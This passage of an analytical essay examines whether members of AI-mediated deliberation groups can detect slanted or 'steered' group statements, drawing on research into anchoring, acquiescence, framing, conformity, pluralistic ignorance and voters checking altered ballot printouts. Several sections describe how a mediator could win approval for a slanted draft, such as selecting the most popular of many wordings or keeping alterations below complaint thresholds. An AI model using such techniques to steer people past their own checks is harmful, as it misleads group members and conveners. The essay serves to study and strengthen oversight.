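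A convener could test for anchoring in group statements in the same way, with two equally well-written drafts that give the same reasons but differ in strength. Members would get one or the other at random and edit it freely. If $D_A$ and $D_B$ are the positions of the two drafts on some scale, and $F_A$ and $F_B$ are the average positions of the edited texts, the pull is

$$\frac{F_A-F_B}{D_A-D_B}$$

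This is the same calculation as for the wheel of fortune. Suppose the drafts score 70 and 40 for support of a congestion charge, and the edited versions average 61 and 49. The gap between the edited versions is 12 points and the gap between the drafts is 30, so the pull is 12/30, or 0.4. If members accepted drafts only for their style and corrected the substance, the edited versions would score about the same and the pull would be close to zero. A high value could still mean that members didn't bother to edit, but that would be nearly as bad for the convener, since the mediator's choice of draft would have decided much of the outcome either way.

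If members favour an AI draft because it is polished, it would help for the convener to let them compare equally polished drafts. If the draft anchors them, they need starting points that lean in different directions. The Habermas Machine shows its groups several drafts at once, which should weaken the pull of any single one, but the drafts all come from one model and may share its slant. Mixing models may not help much, because Claude, DeepSeek and ChatGPT distorted people's opinions in the same direction on nearly every measure that Röttger and colleagues used.

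## How far wording decides who agrees

The wording of a draft, or of the question about it, can lead members to approve a statement they would not approve for its content alone. At sign-off, a convener typically shows members a statement and asks how far they agree with it. Survey researchers have long distrusted such questions because of acquiescence, the tendency to agree with a statement regardless of its content.

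### Agreeing with a statement and its opposite

Researchers measure acquiescence by testing a statement together with its reversal. Suppose 60% of people agree that a congestion charge would do more good than harm, and 55% agree that it would do more harm than good. The two shares add up to 115%, so at least 15% of people must have agreed with both. In general, if shares $a$ and $b$ agree with the two versions,

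$$P(\text{both})\geq a+b-1$$

This is a minimum. If some people rejected both versions, even more must have accepted both, up to 55% in this example.

In practice, researchers usually give the two versions to separate but comparable samples. *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* (Kalton and Schuman, 1982) describes an experiment of this kind by Schuman and Stanley Presser. Among people with an opinion, 59.6% agreed that individuals are more to blame for crime than social conditions, but only 43.2% disagreed with the reverse statement. The other 56.8% agreed with it, so at least 16% would apparently have agreed with either version. If acquiescence inflates agreement equally in both versions, the best estimate of the share who really blame individuals is halfway between 59.6% and 43.2%, or about 51%, which is close to an even split.

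The psychologist Jon Krosnick explains much of this as satisficing, or settling for an easy answer that seems good enough. To answer carefully, a person has to interpret the question, search her memory, weigh what she finds and match the result to one of the options. Krosnick argued that people cut these steps short when the question is hard, when they aren't used to such thinking or when they have little motivation. They tend to look first for reasons why a statement might be true, and agree once they find one. A tired member rating her fourth similar draft may well do this.

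Hill and Roberts (2023) showed how far acquiescence can inflate estimates of what people believe. They asked people in the United States and China 53 questions about rumours, conspiracy theories and political facts, each in an original and a reversed version. In all but one case, more people appeared to hold the belief when they could express it by agreeing. For example, 64% agreed that the FBI director had told Congress about new Clinton emails on a particular day in 2016, but only 22% rejected the statement that he had not. Paying people for correct answers did not solve the problem.

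The size of the effect depends heavily on who is answering. *Survey Quality and Acquiescence Bias* reports that the gap between versions averaged about 15 percentage points in one of the original American samples, 12 in a repeat on the same survey platform, and 5 in a panel with more careful respondents. The same reanalysis found that coding errors for 14 people had distorted Hill and Roberts's result on education. In the more careful panel, educated people acquiesced as much as anyone else.

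Wording also seems to matter less when people are familiar with the subject. In the better panel, it made no significant difference to answers about whether an official in Springfield, Ohio, had confirmed reports of people eating pets, a rumour that had been widely covered in the news. By contrast, Kalton and Schuman describe surveys about proposed laws that hardly anyone had heard of. About 30% of people gave an opinion when the question didn't offer "no opinion" as an answer, but no more than 10% gave one when it explicitly did.

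Members who have spent an hour discussing congestion charges should therefore acquiesce less than people answering a survey about obscure laws. But a draft may also recommend that an independent panel review the charge every two years, which nobody in the group has thought about. Members are more likely to acquiesce to a proposal like that than to the charge itself.

Having members rank statements is one partial remedy, because a habit of agreeing raises every rating but doesn't change the order. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes a process for Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders that ended with participants rating their agreement with each collective statement and then ranking them all. The designers wanted this final vote to guard against errors and bias that AI or human experts had introduced earlier. The ranking shows which statement participants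 preferred, but not whether they accepted any of them. Only the ratings show that, and acquiescence can inflate them.

### Bans, permissions and losses

Wording can also make people less willing to agree. In 1941 Donald Rugg published a comparison of two questions about public speeches against democracy. According to *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion*, 75% of people said no when asked whether the government should allow the speeches, but only 54% said yes when asked whether it should forbid them. Leaving aside the undecided, 25% would allow the speeches and 54% would forbid them, so at least 21% apparently supported neither.

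*Not forbidding isn't allowing* attributes the gap to indifferent people, who say no to both questions because they don't want to forbid something or endorse it. Four experiments with 1,008 German adults supported this explanation.

A convener who wants cars out of the city centre might therefore get more agreement with a draft saying the council "should not allow" them than with one calling for a ban. This is an extrapolation, because Rugg's respondents were refusing permission rather than approving a sentence with "not" in it. The effect is also unreliable. *Positive, negative, and bipolar questions* (Kamoen, Holleman and van den Bergh, 2013) cites an analysis of many forbid/allow experiments in which the effect was large on average but varied greatly, and some experiments showed the reverse.

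In their own 12 experiments, people judged texts using 13 pairs of opposites, such as "personal" and "impersonal". Which word the question used had a consistent effect for only five pairs. People rated a text as 0.59 points more personal, on a scale of about seven points, when asked how impersonal it was than when asked how personal it was. But this effect varied between experiments with a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, so even a well-established average is little help in predicting how a single change of wording will affect a particular draft.

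A better-known framing effect concerns gains and losses. In 1981, Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One programme had a certain result and the other was a gamble. When the certain result was described as 200 people being saved, 72% chose it. When the same result was described as 400 people dying, only 22% did. The Many Labs project later replicated the effect at roughly half the original size.

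This kind of framing is particularly hard to catch at sign-off, because a member who compares the draft with her own opinion will find that the facts match. "Nine in ten shops would stay open" and "one in ten shops would close" can both be faithful to what she wrote.

Referendums raise similar problems. The Scottish government originally proposed to ask voters, "Do you agree that Scotland should be an independent country?" The United Kingdom's Electoral Commission advised dropping "Do you agree" because it could encourage people to say yes, and the 2014 ballot left it out. Swiss voters have often been asked whether to ban something, such as new minarets or military training flights over tourist areas, when they could have been asked whether to allow it.

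The choice between those two forms may affect the debate as well as the vote. In three experiments with 655 people, *Forbid/Allow Asymmetry in Persuasion* found that, after reading arguments on both sides, participants changed their attitudes more when the question was about forbidding something than about allowing it. They also judged the arguments for and against their original view more evenly. So people may be less likely to sign a draft worded as a ban, but may weigh the arguments about it more fairly.

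Adding "or disagree" to the question does little to correct such effects. Kalton and Schuman report that mentioning the opposite answer generally makes only a small difference, whereas spelling out a real alternative often makes a large one. For example, asking "Do you support the charge, or would you rather spend the money on buses?" gives people a real alternative, which "Do you support or oppose the charge?" does not.

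People also readily choose answers they would not have thought of themselves. In another of Schuman and Presser's experiments, people were asked what they most wanted in a job. When they chose from a list, 17.2% picked chances for advancement, but when they answered in their own words, only 1.8% mentioned promotion. Like the list, a draft suggests answers. If it gives "fairness to small businesses" as a main reason for a policy, members may sincerely agree even though none had cared enough to write it down.

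### Statements that everyone can sign

Vague wording can also win agreement. In 1949 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students a personality test and later handed them all the same description, taken largely from an astrology book, as if it were their individual result. It told them, for instance, that they were sometimes sociable and sometimes reserved. On average, the students rated its accuracy at 4.26 on a scale from 0 to 5.

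The description worked because each reader could fill in the details. A group statement that "any congestion charge should be fair" would work the same way. One member might take it to mean that nurses on night shifts pay nothing, and another that everybody pays the same. Both could sign it sincerely without learning that they disagree.

Specific claims also make unanimous agreement less likely. Suppose each member of a five-person group has a 90% chance of accepting any specific claim, independently of the other claims and members. A draft with one such claim has a 59% chance of satisfying everyone, while a draft with five has a 7% chance. Real members often tolerate a point they dislike, so the difference would be smaller, but a system that rewards approval still favors drafts that leave specifics out.

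Designers of these systems know that vague wording can win broad agreement. *Agora* (2026), which describes a tool for practising consensus-finding with AI personas, includes a scoring guide that gives "the wage should be fair" as an example of a statement that may have high support but low quality. *Generative Social Choice* (2025) presents a method in which a language model writes statements for groups of people with similar views. The designers instruct the model to take a single clear stance and be very detailed, and they also set a minimum length.

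Members in the opinion-exclusion test agreed less with drafts written without their opinions, which suggests that blandness doesn't explain all the approval group statements receive. But the gap was less than half a point on a seven-point scale, so a good deal of that approval may have nothing to do with the members' opinions.

A version of Forer's experiment could measure this. Researchers would show members a statement written for a different group that had discussed the same question, and tell them it was their own group's. If 80% approved their real statement and 70% approved the other group's, approval would be weak evidence that the text reflected this group in particular. Some groups will agree with each other, so the fairest comparison would use groups whose written opinions clearly differed.

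### Changes of tone in AI summaries

Framing can also change unintentionally when a model shortens what people said. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four language models summarise 1,000 product reviews and 1,000 news interviews. Another model classified each original and summary as positive, negative or neutral. The classification changed in 21.86% of cases.

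Most of these changes were to or from neutral. Negative interviews often became neutral, and neutral ones became negative almost as often. When positive reviews changed, they mostly became neutral. Complete reversals were rare. For each model and type of text, at most 2.2% of summaries went from negative to positive and at most 1.8% from positive to negative.

The overall figure may be too high, because an unreliable classifier can report a change where there was none. If it classified 90% of texts correctly and its errors were independent, it would report a change in nearly 19% of cases even if every summary kept the original tone. For two of the models, it reported changes in fewer than 15% of reviews, so it must have been more than 90% accurate on reviews or made similar errors on a text and its summary. The models were also small or old by current standards, and Alessa and colleagues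 did not test whether the changes affected readers.

Still, losing strong feeling would matter in a group statement. A member who wrote that higher fares would force her to give up her job might find only "concerns about affordability" in the draft. That phrase is accurate and covers her topic, but other people will take her objection less seriously. Some softening is legitimate when a statement has to represent five people, so it is harder to say when the softening has gone too far.

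Order can affect emphasis too. The summaries in this study tended to resemble the beginning of the original more than the middle or end, and *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* also identifies order bias in AI summaries of public comments. If a mediator reads the members' opinions in sequence, the first opinion may get more prominence simply because it came first.

### Choosing the most popular wording

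These effects matter more when a system writes many drafts and keeps the one that people are most likely to approve, as the Habermas Machine does in its simulated election. Suppose a convener has 32 wordings of the same steered statement, all equally slanted. Average approval is 60%, but it varies from wording to wording with a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 5 percentage points, roughly following a normal distribution. The expected gain from choosing the best is

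$$\sigma\,m_{32}\approx 5\times 2.07\approx 10 \text{ points}$$

where $m_{32}$ is the average highest value among 32 independent draws from a standard normal distribution. The chosen wording would get about 70% approval without being any more faithful. Most of the benefit comes early, since choosing from only eight wordings would already gain about 7 points.

This may make approval worthless as evidence, depending on what the convener compares it with. Suppose that faithful statements average 70% approval, with the same spread, and that faithful and steered statements are equally likely to begin with. The table shows the effect of requiring a fixed level of approval.

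| How the drafts are chosen | Approval required | Steered drafts that pass | Faithful drafts that pass | Chance that a draft that passes is faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One draft of each kind | 65% | 16% | 84% | 84% |
| Best of 32 steered, one faithful | 65% | 99.6% | 84% | 46% |
| Best of 32 of each kind | 65% | 99.6% | Almost 100% | 50% |
| Best of 32 of each kind | 75% | 4% | 99.6% | 96% |

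An approval threshold that works well for single drafts gives the convener almost no evidence that a draft is faithful once a system has selected it from several. A higher threshold restores that evidence, because selection also raises approval of faithful drafts. But to set it, an outside observer would have to know how many drafts the system considered and how much approval a faithful draft normally gets. In a single group of five, approval can only change in steps of 20 percentage points, so a 75% threshold requires approval from four members.

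The calculation is idealised. A single model's 32 drafts may be near-copies of each other, which would leave far fewer real choices. Approval can't exceed 100%, which limits the gain for drafts that are already popular. The system also has to predict approval before anybody votes. If its predictions have a correlation of $\rho$ with actual approval across the wordings, the gain shrinks to $\rho\,\sigma\,m_{32}$. The model that scored summaries in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* had a correlation of about 0.48 with human ratings. At that correlation, the gain would be about 5 points instead of 10.

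Defenders of these systems have a good reply, which is that the same selection can find real common ground. The 32 drafts will usually differ in substance as well as wording, and the most popular one may be popular because it contains a compromise that everyone can accept. If differences in substance and wording affect approval independently, with standard deviations $\sigma_s$ and $\sigma_w$, the share of the gain that comes from substance is

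$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2+\sigma_w^2}$$

If agreement varies by 10 points because of substance and 5 because of wording, 80% of the gain from selecting among drafts comes from substance. If each accounts for 5 points, only half does. Selection is therefore most defensible when the system offers drafts that propose different things.

There is also evidence that texts with broad appeal exist even on divisive subjects. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked 7,434 Americans to rate AI answers to questions about 20 controversial issues, such as abortion and gun control. On every issue, at least one answer won high approval from both sides. Balanced answers, with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs, did so most reliably. On average, the two sides' approval of these answers differed by less than 5%, and each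 side's approval was less than 10% below its approval of answers that took its own side.

However, people who approve of an answer that describes both sides have agreed only that the description is good. A group statement such as "some of us support the charge and others oppose it" could win similar approval without being a compromise or giving the council any guidance, though it may accurately reflect the group's views.

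Stray and colleagues also asked participants whether each answer was fair, whether it was biased and whether it included their view. These ratings correlated strongly with approval. A convener who suspects that members have approved an attractive but slanted draft may therefore learn little by asking them whether it is fair, because those who like it will mostly say yes.

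## Whether people object in front of others

A member who notices a slant and blames the text for it still has to say so. She can do that alone on a questionnaire, but in many groups a facilitator instead reads the draft aloud and asks whether everyone is content. Anyone who isn't then has to object in front of people who seem to be.

### Asch's line experiments

The psychologist Solomon Asch studied a very simple version of this situation in experiments he describes in *Opinions and Social Pressure* (1955). Seven to nine male students sat in a classroom and said aloud, one after another, which of three lines was as long as a fourth. All but one were working for Asch and gave the same wrong answer in 12 of the 18 rounds. The real participant sat near the end of the row, so he heard most of the others answer before his turn.

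People who judge these lines without pressure make mistakes less than 1% of the time, but the 123 participants gave the majority's wrong answer 36.8% of the time. Afterwards, some said they had decided they were wrong and the majority was right. Some had thought the majority was mistaken but didn't want to spoil the results. Others took the disagreement as a sign of some defect in themselves, which they tried to hide.

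These results also show a good deal of independence. The Psychologist reports that 63.2% of the answers went against the majority. About a quarter of the participants never yielded, including some who had come to believe that the majority was right but felt obliged to report what they saw. Sign-off may need only one such person to raise a problem. If a quarter of people will always speak up, a group of five has a 76% chance of containing at least one of them, but the chance is only 44% if just two members have noticed the problem.

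Objecting to a draft is harder than dissenting in Asch's experiment, though. Asch's participants had to answer in every round, so a true answer took no more effort than a false one. When a facilitator asks whether everyone is content, silence counts as a yes, and an objector has to interrupt. Asch's participants could also see the lines in front of them, whereas a member who suspects that a draft is slanted is rarely so sure.

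Asch found that participants made only a quarter as many errors when one other person in the row gave correct answers. Errors also fell, to 9%, when the majority chose a moderately wrong line and one person chose a worse one. A member who objects to a draft for a poor reason may therefore make it easier for someone else to raise a good objection.

Subjects made errors 3.6% of the time when one person opposed them, 13.6% with two opponents and 31.8% with three, but larger majorities added little. A lone objector in a group of five therefore faces nearly as much pressure as one in a larger group.

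### Replications, payment and political opinions

Bond and Smith (1996), in *Culture and Conformity*, combined 133 line-judgment experiments from 17 countries, with 4,627 participants. On average, people gave the majority's wrong answer 29% of the time (25% in close copies of Asch's procedure), but the rate in individual experiments ranged from 0% to 60%. Conformity had declined in the United States since the 1950s, and it was higher in countries where people put more weight on the group than on the individual. Whether the majority were strangers or acquaintances made little difference, so an assembly's members may find it no easier to disagree after several weekends together.

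A more recent experiment is closer to the subject of group statements. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, recruited 210 people on a Swiss campus and seated each with five people working for the researchers. Participants went along with the wrong answer about the lines 33% of the time. When they earned a Swiss franc for each correct answer, the rate fell to 25%.

The same groups then answered five political questions aloud. The researchers decided at random which answer the other five would give.

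| Who should have more power or freedom? | Said yes when the others said yes | Said yes when the others said no |
|---|---|---|
| Federal government | 27% | 3% |
| Trade unions | 72% | 29% |
| Employers' association | 44% | 6% |
| Citizens | 81% | 33% |
| Companies | 46% | 8% |

The average gap is 38 percentage points, which is striking because in most groups the participants had just heard the same people misjudge six sets of lines. But the gap is between participants who heard a group unanimously give one answer and participants who heard a group unanimously give the opposite answer, and nobody answered the questions alone. If both groups had equal influence, each moved answers by about 19 points. Franzen and Mader point out that their participants may have given these general questions little thought before, and that people might hold out longer on an issue they felt strongly about. Members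 who have just written down their opinions on a congestion charge have at least given it some thought.

Actual discussion can change opinions too. Mallinson and Hatemi (2018), in *The effects of information and social conformity on opinion change*, asked 58 people about a local political issue. After a face-to-face group discussion of 30 to 45 minutes, 38% had changed their opinion, compared with 8% of those who had only read information contradicting theirs. Some people in the discussion group may have been persuaded by a good argument, so the difference doesn't measure social pressure alone.

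Higher stakes can make people more or less likely to conform, depending on how hard the task is. In an experiment by Baron and colleagues, which Franzen and Mader summarise, 90 people tried to identify figures they had seen, after two others had given wrong answers. A cash prize for accuracy roughly halved conformity when the task was easy, but increased it when the task was hard. People who badly want to be right but are unsure of their answer have good reason to consider what others think. A member who cares about the statement but has only a vague sense that its emphasis is off may defer to the group for the same reason.

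### How a room of doubters stays silent

In Asch's experiments, the majority really did give a different answer. But members of a group can feel just as isolated when most of them privately doubt something and each believes the others accept it. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance.

In four studies published in 1993, Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller found that college students believed they were less comfortable with heavy drinking on campus than the average student was. Most students can't be less comfortable than the typical one, so some of them must have been wrong. The students made the same mistake about their own friends. Over a semester, the men's attitudes moved towards the norm they wrongly imagined, while the women's did not.

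Miller (2023), in *A century of pluralistic ignorance*, explains how such a mistake arises among people who can see each other. His example is a lecture that nobody understands. Each student keeps quiet for fear of asking a stupid question, but concludes that the others haven't raised their hands because they have understood.

The same thing can happen when a facilitator asks whether everyone is content with a draft:

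1. A member thinks the draft overstates the group's support for a congestion charge, but doesn't want to look difficult or keep people from going home.
2. She keeps a neutral expression and looks around to see whether anyone else is unhappy.
3. She sees nine neutral expressions, and assumes that these people are satisfied.
4. She decides that she is the only one with doubts and says nothing, which gives the other doubters one more reason to think the same about themselves.

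People also tend to overestimate how clearly their feelings show. Miller describes research in which people who tried to show disapproval without causing a scene thought they had made it plainer than they had. Managers, for instance, overestimate how clear their negative feedback is, but not how clear their positive feedback is. A member who says "I suppose that's fine" may believe she has expressed reservations, while the facilitator hears a yes.

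### Defending a text one doubts

People who go along with a group despite private doubts sometimes criticise the person who doesn't, which is another obstacle to objecting. Willer, Kuwabara and Macy (2009) argue in *The False Enforcement of Unpopular Norms* that people do this to look sincere. Someone who has praised a text she doesn't believe in may worry that others can tell, and may attack a critic to seem convinced.

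They first tested this by having 51 students each taste three wine samples, two of which were identical and one of which contained vinegar. The students saw on a screen that four supposed fellow tasters had rated one of the identical samples far below the other. About 53% of the students also rated it lower. A last taster then gave the two samples the same rating, and everyone graded one another's skill. Students who had gone along with the majority graded this dissenter below the conformists when the grades were public, but above them when the grades were anonymous.

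In the second experiment, Willer and colleagues gave 76 students a deliberately unintelligible essay and told them that a prize-winning Harvard philosopher had written it. Students who rated it privately gave it an average of 1.56 on a scale where an A is worth 4 points, while those who rated it publicly, after four others had praised it, gave it 2.73. Again, people who had praised the essay marked down a lone critic only when others could see the marks they gave.

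The difference between 1.56 and 2.73 may not be due to the audience alone. The students who rated the essay privately had not seen the four favourable ratings, and the others may have liked it better partly because they took those ratings as evidence. The marks for the critic are a better test of the audience's effect, because everyone who gave them had seen the same ratings and only the audience differed. They show that some people were harsher on the critic in public than they wanted to be.

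Willer and colleagues suggest, from a small pilot study, that people may need to be somewhat unsure before they conform to a false judgment and defend it. The majority in the pilot praised the wine with vinegar in it and gave a low rating to one without, and the 18 participants rejected this verdict. Bond and Smith likewise found more conformity in the American studies when the lines were closer in length. Social pressure should therefore do little to stop members from objecting to a draft that plainly reverses what they wrote, but much more when the draft is only slightly off.

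In a computer model by Centola, Willer and Macy (2005), a very small number of true believers can set off a wave of conformity and enforcement among people who privately disagree. Real audiences may be harder to fool, as Kim and Zuckerman Sivan (2017) note in *Faking It Is Hard to Do* that people are often alert to the possibility that someone is condemning others to hide their own deviance. Kim and Zuckerman Sivan also distinguish between people who volunteer disapproval and people who express it when asked. A facilitator who responds to an objection by asking what others think of it makes it easy for doubters to side against the objector.

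### Ten members, six of them with doubts

Suppose six of a group's ten members privately doubt a draft, but each will object only after at least two others have. When the facilitator asks whether everyone is content, none of the six objects, however long the facilitator waits. The group unanimously approves a text that most of its members doubt.

If only one of the six doubters objects, the other five still stay silent, because each needs to hear two objections before speaking. But if two object without waiting for others, the remaining four join in.

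We can estimate how often each outcome would occur by assuming that each of the six independently has a 25% chance of speaking without waiting. That is the share of Asch's participants who never yielded, and it is probably too high here because Asch's participants didn't have to interrupt anybody.

| Doubters who speak without waiting | Probability | Objections in the open meeting | Votes against in a secret ballot |
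|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 0 | 6 |
| One | 36% | 1 | 6 |
| Two or more | 47% | 6 | 6 |

The same group with the same doubts could therefore produce no objections, one or six, depending on who is bold that day. In a more timid group, where each doubter has a 10% chance of being bold, all six speak only 11% of the time. The results also depend heavily on the assumption that people need two allies. If one were enough, as Asch's results with a single ally suggest it might be for many people, all six would speak 82% of the time at the original level of boldness.

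If only two members have doubts, neither can hear two others object, so each will speak only if they are bold enough to do so unprompted. This is the more likely situation when a draft drops a condition that only one or two people had set.

With a secret ballot, members don't have to wait for anyone else to object. In the example, six members vote against the draft however bold they are, provided that every doubter votes no. Once the facilitator announces the result, the ballot also corrects the members' beliefs about each other. Learning that others share one's doubts can have lasting effects. *Exposing Pluralistic Ignorance to Reduce Alcohol Use Among College Students* (Schroeder and Prentice, 1998) reports an experiment in which some first-year students discussed the shared misperception about drinking, and others discussed how individuals decide whether to drink. Four to six months later,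 the first group reported drinking less than the second.

But with a yes-or-no ballot, the mediator would not know what to fix. If two of the ten had doubts and voted "no", 80% would still be in favour, and many conveners would publish the draft on that basis.

### How much secrecy helps

Letting people respond in secret helps those who disagree with the group but are afraid to show it. People who have decided that the group must be right, like the participants who told Asch that they were wrong and the others right, would approve the draft even in secret.

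The results differ on how many people are of each kind. Asch's participants conformed less when they wrote their answers down while everyone else spoke. In the wine experiment, anonymity reversed the grades that conformists gave the dissenter. But when Bond and Smith compared studies in which the majority learned the participant's answer with studies in which it didn't, they found no significant difference in conformity, though they had expected hidden answers to reduce it.

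Their comparison is a weak test because only 14 of the 133 experiments hid the answers, and most of the evidence came from comparing laboratories that also differed in other ways. They also left out experiments in which people wrote down an answer before hearing the group. I would trust direct comparisons within one experiment more, but the null result is still a reason not to expect too much from a ballot held after members have heard everyone else approve.

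In an early experiment by Richard Crutchfield, participants saw what the others had supposedly answered but gave their own answers anonymously. According to Franzen and Mader, 19% of 40 people who answered alone agreed that a society may suspend free speech when it feels threatened, compared with 58% of 50 people who saw a group agree with this. The samples were small, but a group can evidently have a large effect even when people answer anonymously.

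The ballot's timing therefore matters as well as its secrecy. A secret ballot held before the open discussion records what members think of the draft before they know the others' views. If the facilitator first asks the room whether everyone is content, and hands out ballot papers after nobody objects, members will already have reason to think the others approve.

### Members who never meet

The Habermas Machine avoids much of this problem because each member responds to it privately. Members can't see each other's expressions or punish a critic, and writing a critique doesn't hold up a meeting. The experiments on audiences therefore give little reason to doubt its results.

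Separating people does not rule out pluralistic ignorance, however. Miller distinguishes the kind that arises among people who watch each other from the kind that arises in large groups, where people judge the whole group from the few members they hear. In a 1972 study at Vassar College, for example, students overestimated how liberal their peers were, apparently because the most liberal students were the most vocal.

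In an AI-mediated group, members may learn about each other's views only from the draft. Suppose that four of five members wrote that bus fares must fall, and the draft leaves fares out. Each of the four could conclude that nobody else had mentioned fares, and approve the draft as a fair account of what the rest of the group thinks. The steered draft would itself create the mistaken belief that leads them to approve it, and a private vote would not correct that belief.

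Showing members an approval rate could bring back another part of the pressure. A doubter who reads that 90% of members approve learns that she is nearly alone, even if she sees no one's disapproval. In an online experiment by Bhanot and Williamson, which Franzen and Mader also describe, 391 people answered trivia questions while the screen showed the most popular answer. They chose that answer more often when a correct answer earned them money, so they seem to have been making sensible use of information rather than fearing disapproval. Following the majority works well when most people know the answer, but a member's vote is supposed to give the convener information that the other votes don't.

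A running total is especially risky because early votes can influence all the later ones. Suppose the ten members from the example now vote in random order, alone and anonymously, while the screen shows the votes so far. The four who like the draft always approve it. The six doubters vote against it unless approvals lead by at least two, in which case they assume they have missed something and approve it.

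Once approvals are two ahead, everyone who follows will approve. Of the 210 possible orders of four contented members and six doubters, 45 reach that point, so the probability is

$$\frac{45}{210}\approx 21\%$$

In these cases, the draft ends with eight, nine or ten approvals out of ten, although six members doubted it. If the screen hid the count until everyone had voted, the draft would get four approvals every time. So even when a convener keeps members apart and guarantees their anonymity, showing the count before everyone has voted can suppress most of their objections.

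## What planted alterations show

In a planted-alteration test, researchers deliberately change a text and count how many of the people approving it object. This tests reading, noticing and speaking up together, whereas most of the experiments so far test them separately. The closest existing test of sign-off used this method with voters.

### One changed race on every ballot

A ballot-marking device is a touchscreen machine that prints a voter's choices on paper. The voter can read the printout before she feeds it into a scanner. The paper is the official record of her vote. A hacked machine could show the right choices on the screen and print the wrong ones. An audit of the paper wouldn't reveal this, because only the voter knows whom she chose.

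For *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (2020), Bernhard, McDonald and colleagues set up mock polling places in two public libraries in Ann Arbor, Michigan. They told the 241 participants that the study was about the usability of a new voting machine. Participants voted in 13 races from the city's 2018 ballot, on real machines that the researchers had reprogrammed to change one race on every printout. An observer noted who looked at the printout for at least two seconds. Participants could report the error to a poll worker, and an exit survey asked whether they had noticed anything odd.

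Ninety-one people voted without any reminder to check the printout. Of these, 40% looked at it, and six (6.6%) told a poll worker that something was wrong. In the survey, 7.8% correctly described the error, so hardly anyone had noticed it without reporting it. The other 150 people saw a sign or heard a spoken reminder, and some also carried a list of candidates to vote for.

| What voters got | People | Looked at the printout | Told a poll worker |
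|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91 | 40% | 6.6% |
| A sign above the scanner | 30 | 13% | 6.7% |
| A reminder before voting | 30 | 47% | 6.7% |
| After printing, a reminder that the paper is the official record | 25 | 92% | 16% |
| After printing, a question about whether they had reviewed each selection | 31 | 39% | 13% |
| A list, and the reminder about the official record | 13 | 100% | 38% |
| A list, and the question about reviewing | 21 | 95% | 86% |

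Across the two spoken reminders given after printing, eight of 56 people (14%) reported the error, compared with six of 91 without a reminder. That difference could be due to chance. The effect of combining the list with the question was far too large to be due to chance. Of the 34 people with a list, 26 voted exactly as it directed, and 73% of those reported the error. The other eight did not follow the list exactly, including four who voted for every Democrat, and only one of the eight noticed the change.

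People can evidently look at a printout without comparing it with anything. With the reminder about the official record, 92% of people looked, but only 16% reported the error. If everyone who reported it had looked, about one in six of those who looked reported it, the same proportion as without the reminder. Two seconds is enough to read about eight words. People who noticed the error took an average of 121 seconds between printing and scanning, compared with 43 seconds for everyone else, although they may have spent some of the extra time reporting it.

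The list may have worked so well partly because it was strange. Everyone received the same random mix of candidates from both parties, and people following unfamiliar instructions have a reason to double-check. Bernhard and colleagues only tentatively recommend that voters bring their own lists, because they didn't test those. The nearest equivalent in a deliberation is the opinion a member wrote before she saw the draft. It records what she thinks, but she can't compare it with the draft item by item, as a voter can compare a list of names with a ballot.

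Some participants trusted the machine too much to check its output. When a poll worker asked about reviewing the printout, one replied, "I checked it on the screen, it better be right." Of the 44 people who mentioned a discrepancy in the survey, five thought they might have caused it themselves.

### Whether people can't check or don't

A low catch rate could mean that people are bad at checking or that they don't try. Kortum, Byrne and Whitmore (2020), in *Voter Verification of BMD Ballots Is a Two-Part Question*, tried to separate these explanations. They gave 108 people in Houston a list of candidates to vote for and altered their printed ballots. Of the 25 people (23%) who examined the printout, 19 (76%) caught at least one change, which was 17.6% of all participants. Repeated reminders raised the share who examined the printout from 2% to 44%.

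Most people who checked their printouts noticed a change, and the main problem was that few checked. The 76% success rate probably overstates people's ability, though, because most of those who checked had chosen to and may have been unusually careful. In about half of all cases, the researchers had also changed 40% of the contests, and someone who misses most of 16 changes on a long ballot may still find one.

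In *Can Voters Detect Errors on Their Printed Ballots?*, Kortum, Byrne and colleagues (2022) then told 64 people that their job was to find any difference between the printout and how they had voted, and let them keep the list. Across 1,440 contests, participants missed three changes and raised one false alarm.

The paper's accuracy figure is 99.8%, but most of the ballot contests it covers were unaltered and easy to get right. The design implies that about 224 contests were altered, so participants still caught nearly 99% of the changes. They did equally well on ballots with five contests and with 40, but took just under a minute to check the shorter ones and almost four minutes to check the longer ones.

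These results leave little doubt that people can check a list of names when they are told to and have the original. They don't show that people could check a group statement equally well. A printed name either matches the list or doesn't, but errors in a sentence can be harder to spot. People in the Moses experiments missed more than a third of them even when looking for errors was their only task. Telling participants to compare should therefore improve sign-off, but much less than it improved voting.

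What people can do under instruction is also weak evidence of what they do in a real polling place. Appel, DeMillo and Stark (2020) warn that most voters don't review these printouts and that those who do often miss changes.

### From one voter to a group

If group members independently object to an altered statement as often as voters who got no reminder complained about their printouts (6.6%), the chance of at least one objection is $1-(1-0.066)^5\approx 29\%$ in a group of five and 97% in a group of fifty. The 6.6% rate comes from only six complaints. A true rate anywhere from about 3% to 14% would fit the data reasonably well, which puts the chance for the group of five between 15% and 52%. The 97% also assumes that all fifty members are in a position to notice the alteration.

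A single objection may achieve nothing. Bernhard and colleagues explain that election officials have no practical way to prove that a machine misprinted a ballot. The voter could be mistaken or lying, and in a large electorate a few people will always report problems that don't exist. Officials therefore have to wait for a certain number of complaints before they take drastic action such as rerunning the election.

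An attack can easily stay below that number. To reverse a result with margin $m$ (as a share of all votes), an attacker has to change $m/2$ of the votes. If voters catch and correct a share $d$ of the altered ballots, the attacker has to alter more of them to make up for it, and the share of voters who complain is

$$a=\frac{m\,d}{2(1-d)}$$

Fewer than one voter in 5,000 would complain with a margin of 0.5% and a catch rate of 6.6%. About one in 67 would complain if the catch rate were 86%, the rate from the best combination of list and question.

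A convener has the same difficulty if she only counts objections. Suppose that 5% of members object to a faithful statement because they misread it or dislike the outcome. In a group of fifty, there is a 92% chance of at least one such objection. If the statement is altered and 6.6% of members would notice, the chance of at least one objection of either kind rises to 99.7%. An objection is very likely whether or not the statement has been altered, so receiving one is almost no evidence of an alteration.

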